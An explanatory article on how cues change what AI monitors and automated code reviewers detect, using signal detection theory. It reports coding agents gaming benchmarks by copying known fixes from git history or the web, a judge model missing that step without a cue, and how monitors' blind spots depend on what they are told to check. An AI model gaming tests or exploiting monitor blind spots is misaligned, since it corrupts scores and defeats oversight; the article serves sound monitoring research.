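# Cued and uncued detection in AI monitors and automated reviewers

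## What it means to cue a monitor

An AI monitor is an AI model that reads another system's actions, reasoning or output and flags misbehaviour. An automated reviewer is an AI model that checks a piece of work, such as code or a scientific paper, for faults. Both work from written instructions, and the person writing them has to decide how much to reveal about the fault. A cue is information, supplied before or during a review, about what fault to expect, where it may be or how likely it is. Uncued detection means finding a fault without a cue. A model can miss a fault that it would have found in the same text with a cue.

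One example comes from SWE-bench, a test of coding agents (AI models that work on a task over many steps, running commands as they go). The agent receives a description of a real bug in a public software project, along with the project's code from before anyone fixed the bug, and has to write a fix. Scores on one version of the test became a standard figure in announcements of new models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The projects keep their records in git, a tool that stores every past change. In some copies of the test, those records also included changes made after the bug was reported, among them the human programmers' fix. An agent could run the command `git log`, find the fix and copy it. Jacob Kahn reported the loophole on SWE-bench's GitHub page in September 2025. The first evaluation of the coding model iQuest-Coder-V1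 later had the same problem because it used outdated copies of the test.

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, took the `git log` step from one of the iQuest runs in which the agent had done this. They gave it, word for word, to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model acting as judge, and asked it to look for suspicious or problematic patterns. Opus 4.6 rated the step as not suspicious and described it as "a routine investigation step". When they asked again with a description of the exploit, Opus 4.6 flagged the step.

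This comparison covers one step and one judge, and it lacks a control. Programmers often run `git log` for innocent reasons, such as finding out when a line of code changed. Zhong and colleagues do not report showing the judge an innocent `git log` step together with the description of the exploit. A judge that flagged every such command after reading the description would have produced the same result. The description also told the judge something it may not have known, that the answer was in the project's history. Without that fact, "routine" is a fair reading of the command. The case therefore shows that a cue can reverse a verdict, but not whether the cue made the judge any better at telling cheating from ordinary work.

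The behaviour was not rare, and it could inflate scores. On Commit0, another coding test with the same flaw, Zhong and colleagues found MiniMax-M2.5 copying code out of the history. Its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% once the maintainers removed the old records. At Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, had an auditor model check 731 runs by the newer Claude Opus 4.8 for signs that the agent had retrieved the known answer. The auditor found that agents had mined the git history in 9% of runs and found the fix on the public web in 57%. SWE-bench's maintainers have since stripped the later history from their copies (Cursor's predated the change), and the research group Epoch AI deletes it before each run (*SWE-bench Verified*). These changes close one known hole, but nobody could have made them, or written a prompt about the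 hole, before somebody noticed it.

### What a monitor can get right and wrong

The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists monitoring as one part of oversight, alongside auditing models before deployment and investigating incidents. The main reason to use a model as the monitor is the volume of material. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off a moderate-severity alert, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level.

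Some monitors return a yes or no, and others return a score, such as the 1-to-10 severity scale used by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Someone has to choose the score at which a person gets an alert, so both kinds of monitor end in a decision to flag an item or not. The item either contains a fault or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The invented counts below are for a monitor that reads 1,000 runs, 50 of which contain cheating.

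| | Monitor flags the run | Monitor does not flag the run |
|---|---|---|
| Run contains cheating (50) | 40 hits | 10 misses |
| Run is clean (950) | 95 false alarms | 855 correct rejections |

The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the monitor flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean items that it flags, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. A false-alarm rate is easy to underrate because it is a share of the clean items, which far outnumber the faulty ones here. Only 40 of this monitor's 135 flags are correct. At OpenAI's scale, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand over ten million clean runs would mean 10,000 false alerts.

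The word "sensitivity" causes confusion because its meaning differs between fields. In medicine it means the hit rate. Psychologists, including Hawkins et al. (1990), use it for how well an observer separates targets from non-targets, regardless of how much evidence the observer requires before saying yes. A monitor that flagged all 1,000 runs would have perfect sensitivity in the medical sense and none in the psychological sense. "Hit rate" is a clearer name for the medical meaning, and "discrimination" for the psychological one.

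Misses are the hardest of the four to count, since a missed fault leaves no alert behind. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's evidence was that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. That is reassuring about misbehaviour people notice, but the employees and the monitor may well overlook the same cases, and this comparison can't reveal those. AISI staff revised a monitor for cheating in their own evaluations several times to cut false alarms, then ran it on hand-picked examples of cheating to estimate how many it missed. They treat the resulting counts of cheating as a lower bound. Like the employee reports, a hand-picked set contains only the kinds of cheating somebody already recognised.

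### Kinds of cue and how strong they are

A cue can be about what the fault is, where it is or how likely it is. "The agent may have copied the official fix" names a possible fault. "Look closely at steps 40 to 45" gives a location without indicating what is wrong there. "About one run in twenty contains cheating" gives only a likelihood.

Real prompts tend to mix these. Zhong and colleagues mainly told their judge what to look for, which was agents retrieving the finished patch instead of solving the problem. But they also named the command these agents use, which indicates where in a run to look, and they presented the exploit as something that had really happened, which is a reason to think it more likely to have happened again. Any of the three could have changed the verdict, and a single before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

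Cues about what the fault is can also be ranked by strength. The example prompts here are all for a monitor reading a coding agent's run.

| Strength of the cue | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| No mention of faults | "Summarise what the agent did in this run." |
| Report any problem | "Read this run and report anything suspicious or problematic." |
| A named category | "Decide whether the agent cheated on the test." |
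| The exact fault | "Some agents use `git log` to find the official fix and copy it. Decide whether this one did." |

In the git-history case, the judge, Opus 4.6, was first asked to report any problem, then given a question describing the exact fault. These questions match the second and fourth rows of the table. Nobody tried the third, and it would be useful to know whether the word "cheating" alone would have been enough.

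Prompts in use do not always fit one row. For a separate experiment, Zhong and colleagues wrote a prompt in which they asked the monitor whether the agent was cheating and left it to judge what counts as cheating. This cue is a named category. They also wrote in the prompt that modifying the tests is never acceptable, which is close to a description of the exact fault if the agent edits a test file. If the agent reads the git history instead, the cue is still only a category. The strength of a cue therefore depends on both the prompt and the fault, and the same prompt can be a strong cue for one fault and a weak cue for another.

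A more specific cue also covers fewer faults. A prompt that describes the `git log` trick covers only that trick, whereas a request to report any problem covers every fault. If the run contains some other fault instead, the more specific prompt directs the monitor to look for something that is not there.

### Valid, neutral and misdirected cues

Psychologists worked out how to measure both sides of this in the 1970s. In an experiment that Michael Posner, Mary Jo Nissen and William Ogden published in 1978, people looked at the centre of a screen and saw a cue indicating whether a small square was more likely to appear on the left or the right. The square appeared one second later, and they pressed a single key as soon as they saw it. The cue was right 80% of the time. On other trials the cue was neutral and both sides were equally likely. People responded fastest when the square appeared on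 the cued side and slowest when it appeared on the other side. Eye tracking showed that their eyes moved by more than one degree on fewer than 4% of trials, so the cue was shifting attention and not just gaze.

Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980), in *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, repeated the design with letters as targets and twelve volunteers. An arrow was the directional cue and a plus sign the neutral one. No letter appeared on about a quarter of trials, which discouraged people from pressing the key on the cue alone. Reaction times averaged 249 milliseconds when the letter appeared on the side the arrow indicated, 266 after the plus sign, and 297 when the letter appeared on the wrong side. Compared with the neutral cue, a valid arrow sped up responses by 17 milliseconds and a misdirected one slowed them by 31.

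The neutral condition makes it possible to measure separately how much a valid cue helps (17 milliseconds) and how much a misdirected cue harms (31 milliseconds). Comparing only valid with misdirected cues would have shown a gap of 48 milliseconds, but not how much of it was help and how much was harm. Most earlier studies compared only valid with neutral cues, which would have left out the harm.

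The same volunteers sometimes also received a cue about which letter to expect, but it made almost no difference. They responded in 267 milliseconds to the expected letter, 274 with no letter cue and 270 to an unexpected letter. The cue was no use because every letter called for the same key press, so this result doesn't show that cues about what to look for are weak in general. Posner and colleagues expected knowledge of a target's shape to matter when people have to pick the target out of background noise, and a monitor reading a long run is much closer to that situation. Decades later, Posner's *Orienting of attention* (2014) made a similar point about location. An advance cue about where to look saves a great deal of time on a crowded screen. It adds little on an empty one, where a sudden flash attracts attention by itself, although recovering from a wrong cue is slow.

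Reaction time is the wrong measure for a monitor because what matters is what the monitor catches. In *Enhancement of perceptual sensitivity as the result of selectively attending*, Bashinski and Bacharach (1980) ran Posner's design with a target so brief (12 to 15 milliseconds) that people often missed it, and counted hits and false alarms. The hit rate was 0.83 with a valid cue, 0.56 with a neutral cue and 0.53 with a misdirected one. Compared with the neutral cue, the valid cue raised the hit rate by 0.27 and the misdirected cue lowered it by only 0.03. These results came from three observers, who each completed thousands of trials.

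Bashinski and Bacharach had more difficulty with false alarms. When no target appears, an arrow can't be right or wrong, so false alarms can't be sorted into those that follow valid cues and those that follow misdirected ones. They first pooled all the blank trials that followed an arrow, which gave a false-alarm rate of 0.22, the same as after the neutral cue. Then they split the false alarms by where the observer claimed to have seen the target, and got 0.17 for the side the arrow indicated and 0.37 for the other side. The choice of method changed the apparent effect of misdirection. With the split rates, two of the three observers performed clearly worse when misdirected, while the pooled rates had shown no such effect.

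The definitions carry over to monitors, with the same complication. A valid cue names or points to a fault that is present, while a misdirected cue names or points to something else. Both terms apply only to faulty items, because a clean item has no fault for a cue to identify. For clean items, the relevant measure is how many the monitor flags under each prompt.

A request to report any problem is the closest match to Posner's plus sign, which warned people that a target might be coming without showing where. The request likewise alerts a monitor to a possible fault without specifying what kind. The benefit of a valid cue is the hit rate with that cue minus the hit rate with the neutral request. The harm from a misdirected cue is the neutral hit rate minus the hit rate with that cue. Posner's volunteers knew the arrow would be wrong a fifth of the time, whereas a monitor's instructions seldom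 include how reliable they are.

The git-history case compared a neutral prompt with a valid one, so it could show whether a valid cue helps detection but not whether a misdirected one hurts it. In the audit at Cursor, agents took the fix from the web about six times as often as from the git history. If Jain had told the auditor only about `git log`, the cue would have been misdirected in most of the runs where the agent copied an answer. The auditor might still have caught the web lookups, since they are another way of copying the same fix, or it might have missed them while checking for git commands.

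## Better detection versus a lower threshold for reporting

A monitor that catches more cheating after a cue may have become better at recognising cheating, or it may be flagging more of everything. Both would raise the hit rate, so signal detection theory uses the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together to tell them apart. According to Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, the theory dates from the 1950s and became the main way to analyse experiments in which people try to detect a faint sight or sound. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the senses, and researchers now apply it to language models.

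### Two bell curves and a threshold

Suppose a monitor gives each run a score for how strong the evidence is that something is wrong. The scores of clean runs form a bell curve, with most near the average and a few high because the runs contain odd but innocent commands. The scores of faulty runs form another bell curve further to the right. The two curves overlap because a run with a subtle fault can look more ordinary than an unusual clean run. The monitor flags every run that scores above a threshold. The hit rate is the share of faulty runs above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean runs above it.

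Discrimination, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures a curve's spread, and the basic theory assumes it is the same for both curves. When d' is 0, the curves coincide, and the monitor flags faulty and clean runs at the same rate wherever the threshold is set.

Both d' and the threshold can be worked out from the two rates alone. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve: z(p) is the point with a share p of the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Put the centre of the clean curve at 0, which puts the centre of the faulty curve at d'. A monitor that flags 10% of clean runs must have its threshold at 1.28, because 10% of the clean curve lies beyond that point. In general the threshold is at −z(false-alarm rate). The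 same reasoning on the faulty curve puts it at d' − z(hit rate). Both expressions describe one threshold, so they are equal, and rearranging gives:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The usual measure of the threshold, c, is its distance from the midpoint between the two centres. Subtracting d'/2 from the threshold's position gives:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

When c = 0, the monitor misses faulty runs at the same rate as it flags clean ones. c is positive if the monitor flags less readily than this and negative if it flags more readily.

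### One hit rate, two different cues

Here is an invented monitor, first without a cue and then with each of two cues.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncued | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Cue A | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.28 | −0.20 |
| Cue B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Both cues raise the hit rate from 0.50 to 0.80. Cue A leaves d' at 1.28, so the monitor separates faulty from clean runs no better than before and has only lowered its threshold. Cue B raises d' to 2.12 with no extra false alarms, so it does improve discrimination. An evaluation that used only faulty runs would give the same result for both cues.

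The value of c also falls with Cue B, from 0.64 to 0.22, although the monitor flags clean runs exactly as often as before. The threshold has not moved relative to the clean runs, but the faulty curve has moved to the right, and so has the midpoint, which is now closer to the threshold. A change in c is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing the false-alarm rate.

In a batch of 1,000 runs with 50 faulty ones, the uncued monitor catches 25 and raises 95 false alarms. With cue A, it catches 15 more and raises about 219 more false alarms, or roughly 15 for each extra catch. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if a miss is very harmful. But the operator could have made the same tradeoff without a cue by sending alerts at a lower score.

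Overall accuracy can also hide the difference. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared models on a test of whether an AI agent should call a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, distinguished cases that needed the tool from cases that didn't about equally well. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on the two kinds of case) was 0.65 and 0.64. But one had a high threshold and rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other had a low threshold and called it on most examples.

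The location cue in Bashinski and Bacharach's experiment looks more like Cue B, since a valid arrow raised hits without raising pooled false alarms. The d' calculated from their averages was 0.92 after the neutral cue and 1.73 after a valid one.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, with the two bell curves fixed, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The uncued monitor and the monitor with Cue A are two points on the same curve, while the monitor with Cue B is on a higher one. If a monitor has no discrimination, its curve is a diagonal line because its hit rate and false-alarm rate are always equal.

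The area under the curve measures discrimination independently of any threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the scores for faulty and clean items follow bell curves of equal width, the area equals the share of a standard bell curve to the left of d'/√2. That gives 0.82 for both the uncued monitor and Cue A, and 0.93 for Cue B.

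### Why a cue about likelihood should move the threshold

Some cues should lower the threshold, because when faults are more common, weaker evidence is enough to make a fault more likely than not. The threshold that gives the most correct answers is c = ln(odds that an item is clean) / d'. For the invented monitor with a d' of 1.28, a cue that half the runs are faulty, instead of one in five, should move c from 1.08 to 0. The hit rate then rises from 33% to 74% and the false-alarm rate from 4% to 26%, even though the cue contains no information about what a fault looks like.

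*Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal* tested volunteers who judged whether a pattern tilted left or right after a cue that was correct two-thirds of the time. The cue changed their decision threshold but not the sensory evidence. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave language models a stated base rate when they judged whether German texts were human-written or AI-generated. Their answers shifted too, but often by the wrong amount. Models that had only been through initial training shifted less than the stated odds warranted, and most of the versions trained further to act as assistants shifted more.

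### Eight models reviewing the same code

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how the text around a piece of code affects automated reviewers. They asked eight language models whether the same code was safe or vulnerable (open to attack) when the surrounding text changed. Their main test set has 435 vulnerable C or C++ samples, each with a benign counterpart. They used a neutral prompt and six pairs of contexts, each pair with a reassuring and an alarming version.

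| What the context describes | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Author's security background | Principal security engineer, formerly at Google's Project Zero | Newly hired junior developer |
| Author's general record | Long-time contributor with thousands of accepted changes | First-time contributor with an inefficient, rejected change elsewhere |
| Consequences | Recognising safe code prevents delays | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a breach |
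| Task | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of the guidelines |
| Earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code SAFE | An automated analysis marked it VULNERABLE |
| Earlier checks | The code passed its pre-merge checks | The code did not pass |

Every model changed its verdicts in response to at least some of these prompt changes. Changing the stated consequences or the task had the most consistent effect, and all eight models found more vulnerabilities under the alarming version of each. Compared with the neutral prompt, the statement about preventing delays cut the hit rate by 25 points on average, whereas the warning about a breach barely changed it. In the task wording, asking for violations raised the hit rate by 16 points, while asking for compliance lowered it by less than 4.

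The effects of author and earlier verdicts varied more. The five open models flagged more code from low-status authors, but GPT 5.2 flagged more when the author was a security expert. Shahriar and colleagues found that the author's security background changed which vulnerabilities Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed but had little effect on the total. It missed 12 only when the author was the expert and 15 only when the author was the junior developer. An explicit earlier verdict of VULNERABLE made most models flag more, but made GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3 flag less. These effects went in largely the same direction on further sets of Java and Python code, but those sets contained only vulnerable samples and so could not reveal false alarms.

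Across the 48 combinations of model and context pair on the C and C++ pairs, a hit rate one point higher went with a false-alarm rate 0.994 points higher. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, mostly stayed between 0.49 and 0.55. Shahriar and colleagues concluded that the context made models more or less willing to call code vulnerable without making them better at recognising vulnerable code.

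The models' explanations support the idea that the threshold for reporting was lower. GPT 5.2 called nine vulnerable samples safe under both the neutral prompt and the junior-developer prompt, but called them vulnerable when the prompt said the author was a security expert. The hit rate counts all nine as successes, but GPT 5.2 identified the actual fault in only two, was partly right about two others and was clearly wrong about five.

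The study's appendix gives the hit and false-alarm rates needed to calculate d' and c. These are the results for three of the models under some of the contexts that affected them most.

| Model and context | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3, neutral | 52.2% | 49.4% | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA 3.3, safe code prevents delays | 10.6% | 6.9% | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| LLaMA 3.3, first-time contributor | 85.3% | 79.9% | 0.21 | −0.94 |
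| DeepSeek V3.1, neutral | 32.6% | 27.9% | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, earlier verdict SAFE | 20.3% | 18.2% | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, earlier verdict VULNERABLE | 45.7% | 38.5% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 Coder, neutral | 39.3% | 38.2% | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 Coder, identify violations | 75.5% | 74.8% | 0.02 | −0.68 |

Across the 13 prompts, LLaMA 3.3's hit rate ranges from 11% to 85% while its d' never exceeds 0.23, so its threshold for reporting clearly changed. With 435 samples of each kind, the standard error of each d' is about 0.1, so most of the differences in d' between prompts could be chance.

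### What the equal rises can and cannot show

The d' column also shows a weakness in the study. The models could barely tell vulnerable code from benign code before anyone added a cue, since their precision under the neutral prompt was near 0.5. When a test set has as many clean items as faulty ones, precision is the hit rate divided by the sum of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so it equals 0.5 exactly when the two rates are the same and d' is 0.

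When a monitor performs near chance, hits and false alarms have to rise by about the same amount, whatever causes the rise. With reasonable discrimination, a change of threshold can raise them unequally and lower precision. In the invented example, Cue A only lowers the threshold, and on a balanced set hits rise by 30 points, false alarms rise by 23, and precision falls from 0.83 to 0.71. Flat precision and equal rises therefore suggest poor discrimination more than a change of threshold.

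This makes the study a weak test of whether cues do harm. LLaMA 3.3 started with a d' of 0.07, which left almost no room for a drop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at 0.27, and its d' fell to about zero with the warning about a breach but stayed at 0.26 with an earlier verdict of VULNERABLE. This suggests that one cue may do harm, but the effect is too small to support a conclusion.

Shahriar and colleagues' measure of usefulness can't distinguish better detection from a lower threshold for reporting. It subtracts the rise in false alarms from the rise in hits, and it was never positive for the three commercial models. But the gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate shrinks whenever a model that already flags most code lowers its threshold further. With the request to identify violations, Gemini 2.5 Pro's hit rate rose from 92% to 97% and its false-alarm rate from about 80% to 94%, which narrowed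 the gap from 12 points to 2.5. Lowering the threshold that far with no loss of discrimination would have narrowed it to about 4 points.

The study had much more room to show an improvement but found little, and its cues gave little reason to expect one. The author's identity and the earlier verdict mainly concern how likely a fault is, and the statements about consequences concern how bad different mistakes would be. Only the task pair changes what the model should look for, and even "potential violations" names no particular fault. No prompt told a model to check, for example, whether the program uses memory after releasing it. The results fit the theory's prediction for cues about likelihood and consequences, but they don't show what happens when a cue names the fault.

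Shahriar and colleagues see the extra false alarms as evidence of bias. They argue that a suspicious context might justify a closer look, but that a closer look at benign code should find nothing. That would be true for a reviewer who could settle the question by looking harder. A reviewer who remains unsure should flag more code when faults become more likely, including more benign code. The invented explanations are better evidence of bias, because a change in how likely faults are doesn't justify describing one that isn't there.

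### Models that start well above chance

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied models with much better discrimination. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts (standing instructions that come before a user's message). They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. Average d' was about 2.4, so a drop in discrimination would have been easy to see.

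Each instruction had versions at three levels of detail: a vague priority such as safety, explicit conditions for applying it, and those conditions plus a default for uncertain cases. As the detail increased, the criterion c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, while sensitivity d' barely changed, at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. More specific instructions made models more likely to refuse, but not reliably better at choosing what to refuse. The type of instruction had some effect on d', which was 2.46 when the prompt told the model to answer directly and 2.25 when it told the model to rely on evidence, but the direction of such differences varied between models.

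Refusing requests is a different task from finding a fault in a long piece of work, and the three most advanced models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. Still, these results are stronger evidence that general instructions mostly change the threshold than equal rises in hits and false alarms when detection is near chance.

New evidence can improve discrimination more than reworded instructions can. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), language models checked the work of medical AI agents for errors. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they could not distinguish errors that left the answer unchanged from correct cases (a discrimination score of −0.01), and they flagged 56% of the correct cases. With the full record of the agent's work, including what the patient database had returned, the score rose to 0.75. Rewording the judges' instructions changed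 the score by at most 0.10. A cue that supplies a missing fact may work more like the database record than like a reworded instruction. The description of the `git log` exploit supplied such a fact, so it could plausibly have improved discrimination as well as lowering the threshold.

### When d' misleads

The formula for d' assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. The curve for faulty items is often wider, because some faults are blatant and others are barely visible. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) gives the example of an observer whose target curve is one and a half times as wide as the other. With a strict threshold, this observer gets 63% hits and 16% false alarms, and the formula gives a d' of 1.33. With a lenient threshold, the rates are 95% and 84%, and d' is 0.67. The observer's ability has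 not changed, and a version of the measure that allows for the different widths gives 1.18 at both thresholds. A cue that only moved this observer from the strict threshold to the lenient one would therefore appear to halve discrimination.

This can happen with language models too. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, used the probability that three small models assigned to their own trivia answers as evidence of whether the answers were right. The curve for wrong answers was about 0.5 to 0.85 times as wide as the curve for right ones. We can't assume that a monitor's curves have the same ratio, or that they are equally wide.

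A single hit rate and false-alarm rate cannot reveal the problem, because many differently shaped ROC curves pass through the same point. A monitor that returns a score from 1 to 10 provides several points from the same run, one for each score at which it could send an alert. If the cued and uncued curves cross, the area under them can also mislead, and it is safer to compare hit rates at the false-alarm rate the operator can tolerate. Confidence ratings can replace scores only if they carry information about whether the decision is correct. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models accept or reject restaurant recommendations. One model, qwen3-next-80b, reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

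Hit rates of 0 or 1 are also a problem, because z is infinite there. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of flagged items and 1 to the total before calculating each rate. Gupta and Tanwisuth take this correction from Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999). It makes d' depend on the size of the test. Chen and colleagues varied how much detail the recommending assistant gave about its checks. When it gave a detailed account, the reviewing models rejected all of roughly 285 flawed recommendations and 60% of the sound ones, for a d' of 2.66. If there had been ten times as many flawed recommendations and the models had rejected them all, the same correction would have given about 3.3.

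Chen and colleagues report that d' stayed roughly flat as the accounts grew longer and false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. Hits stayed between 99% and 100% throughout, so that conclusion depends on a handful of misses and the correction. Their test could have shown a large drop in hits but not a rise, because hits were already near 100%. A test of cues needs faults that the uncued monitor sometimes catches and sometimes misses.

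Even an accurate c can reflect a preference for one answer word as well as the threshold for reporting. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question so that "no" meant using it. Four of the 16 models they tested this way had looked cautious mainly because they were biased toward the word "no". The same bias can affect a monitor's c if the question is "is this run clean?" in the cued prompt and "is there a problem?" in the uncued one. The question and the answer options should therefore stay the same when the cue changes.

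## Why detection gets harder when the fault could be anything

A cue about how common or serious faults are gives a monitor a reason to move its threshold. A cue that names the fault also shortens the list of things to check. Without one, a monitor reviewing a coding run must look for any problem, including copied answers, edited tests and leaked passwords. A clean run can look suspicious on any of these counts by chance, and a longer list makes this more likely to happen at least once. To keep the same false alarm rate, the monitor has to require stronger evidence on every count, so it misses some real faults it would have caught with a shorter list, even if it reads every line with full attention.

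Psychologists call this problem signal uncertainty. *Physiological implications of psychophysical data* (Tanner, 1961) compared people listening for a faint tone in noise with an ideal observer, a mathematical detector that makes the best possible use of the evidence. The people did worse, even though they had just heard samples of the tone. Tanner argued that they did worse because they could not remember its exact pitch, timing and length, so they were in effect listening for several tones.

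To test this, Tanner's group added a steady background tone at the signal's pitch, so listeners had to remember only when the signal would start and how long it would last. After a correction for other losses, the four listeners performed like an ideal observer considering about 5 to 12 possible signals. When the background tone also started and stopped with the signal, the remaining shortfall looked like ordinary added noise rather than uncertainty. Pelli's (1985) *Uncertainty explains many aspects of visual contrast detection and discrimination* turned Tanner's idea into a model of vision in which the observer is unsure which of many signals to expect and chooses the most likely one.

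Medical imaging researchers classify detection tasks by how much the reader knows about the abnormality beforehand. In a "signal known exactly" task, the abnormality is always the same and the reader knows what it looks like. In a "signal known statistically" task, it varies from image to image and the reader doesn't know which version to expect. Eckstein, Pham and Abbey (2002), in *Effect of image compression for model and human observers in signal-known-statistically tasks*, also used a task between these two, where the abnormality varied but the reader was told before each image which one to look for. They added simulated defects to real X-ray images of heart arteries. Knowing which defect to look for improved the performance of a mathematical observer and, to a lesser extent, of people.

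### The cost of each extra possibility

Suppose a reader, human or model, keeps a separate score, called a channel, for each of M possible faults. In a clean item, every channel contains only noise, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A fault adds 3 to its own channel and does not change the others. The reader flags the item if the largest score exceeds a threshold t.

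Let Φ(t) be the share of the standard bell curve below t. A clean item escapes a flag only if all M scores stay below t. Each does so with probability Φ(t), and because the channels are independent, the probabilities multiply:

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)^M

A faulty item escapes only if the M − 1 channels without the fault stay below t and the fault's own channel does too. Since the fault adds 3, the noise in its channel has to be below t − 3:

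hit rate = 1 − Φ(t − 3) × Φ(t)^(M − 1)

In *Detection uncertainty and the facilitation of chromatic detection by luminance contours*, Eskew, Stromeyer and colleagues (1991) derive both formulas from Pelli's model, for a signal of any strength. Comparing short and long lists fairly requires the same false-alarm rate for each. For a rate of 5%, Φ(t) must equal 0.95^(1/M). With ten possible faults, that is 0.9949, so t is 2.57. The fault's own channel exceeds 2.57 about 67% of the time, and noise in the other nine channels raises the hit rate to 68%.

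| Possible faults (M) | Threshold t | Hit rate at 5% false alarms | d' from these two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.91 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 0.68 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 3.28 | 0.42 | 1.44 |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 0.23 | 0.90 |

The reader is equally good at judging any single fault in all four rows. With a thousand possible faults, it misses more than three-quarters of them, but it would catch nine in ten if told which fault to look for. A valid cue that cuts the list from ten to one raises d' from 2.12 to 3. In signal detection theory, this counts as better discrimination and not just a lower threshold, even though the reader has learned nothing new about what the fault looks like.

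Some hits in the table are what Eskew and colleagues call spurious hits, in which noise in an unrelated channel triggers a flag on an item that is faulty. With a thousand channels, the fault's own channel exceeds the threshold in only 19% of faulty items, and noise in other channels accounts for the other 4 points of the hit rate. A test that also checks the reader's explanation would remove most spurious hits.

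Swensson and Judy (1981), in *Detection of noisy visual targets*, note that when the bell curves have equal widths, flagging on the largest score performs very close to the best possible way of combining all the scores. A better rule would therefore hardly help, because the loss comes from not knowing which fault to look for.

### How closely people follow the model

Swensson and Judy tested the rule with simulated CT scans, each a noisy picture of a ring that might contain one small dark spot. They told observers that the spot, if present, would be in one particular location or in one of two, four or eight. Average detectability, on the same scale as d', was 1.64 for one location and fell to 1.18 for two, 1.00 for four and 0.79 for eight. Observers could take as long as they liked, so lack of time can't explain the fall. The model predicted 1.33, 1.06 and 0.82 for two, four and eight locations,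 using only the figure for one location. This part of the study had only five observers and 40 images with a spot, but the results are close to the predictions.

Uncertainty was only part of what limited the observers, who lost information about the spot even when they knew exactly where to look. In the main experiment, the six observers averaged 1.54 with a perfect location cue, while a mathematical filter matched to the spot would have scored 2.64.

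The model also works for tasks that are more like a monitor's job. In *Detection of visual signals consisting of multiple information sources*, Elvers showed people rows of gauges in which any of three patterns of readings counted as a signal. Their performance when any of the three might appear could be predicted from their performance with a single pattern.

Other experiments found smaller or larger losses. Dai (1993), in *Decision rules in spectral-shape discrimination with and without signal uncertainty*, reports that listeners needed a signal only about 3 decibels stronger when they didn't know its frequency, whereas an ideal observer would have needed one 8 decibels stronger. One possible reason is that people's decisions are noisy even when they know the signal, for instance because their threshold drifts, so they gain less from knowing it. *Comparing integration rules in visual search*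 reports a larger loss than predicted in a task where people looked for a tilted line among vertical ones. The largest-score rule fits well when people know which way the target will tilt. When it can tilt either way and they have to identify the direction, performance falls much faster as lines are added than the rule predicts. A monitor that has to name the fault as well as flag it could have the same difficulty.

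### When the cue names the wrong fault

An exclusive cue makes the reader check for one fault and ignore the rest. If the cue is valid, the hit rate is 0.91, as in the first row of the table. If the fault is in another channel, the hit rate is 0.05, the same as the false-alarm rate on clean items, because the reader is responding only to noise in the channel it checks.

Let p be the share of faulty items for which the cue names the right fault. The average hit rate with the cue is then 0.912p + 0.05(1 − p). With ten possible faults, the uncued reader gets 0.682, so the cue breaks even when:

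p = (0.682 − 0.05) / (0.912 − 0.05) = 0.73

An exclusive cue therefore has to be right about 73% of the time before it catches more faults than no cue. The figure falls to 43% with a hundred possible faults and 21% with a thousand, because an uncued reader detects faults less reliably when more are possible. These figures assume that every miss is equally harmful and that the mix of faults stays the same. The mix may change if the agent under review can find out what the monitor checks.

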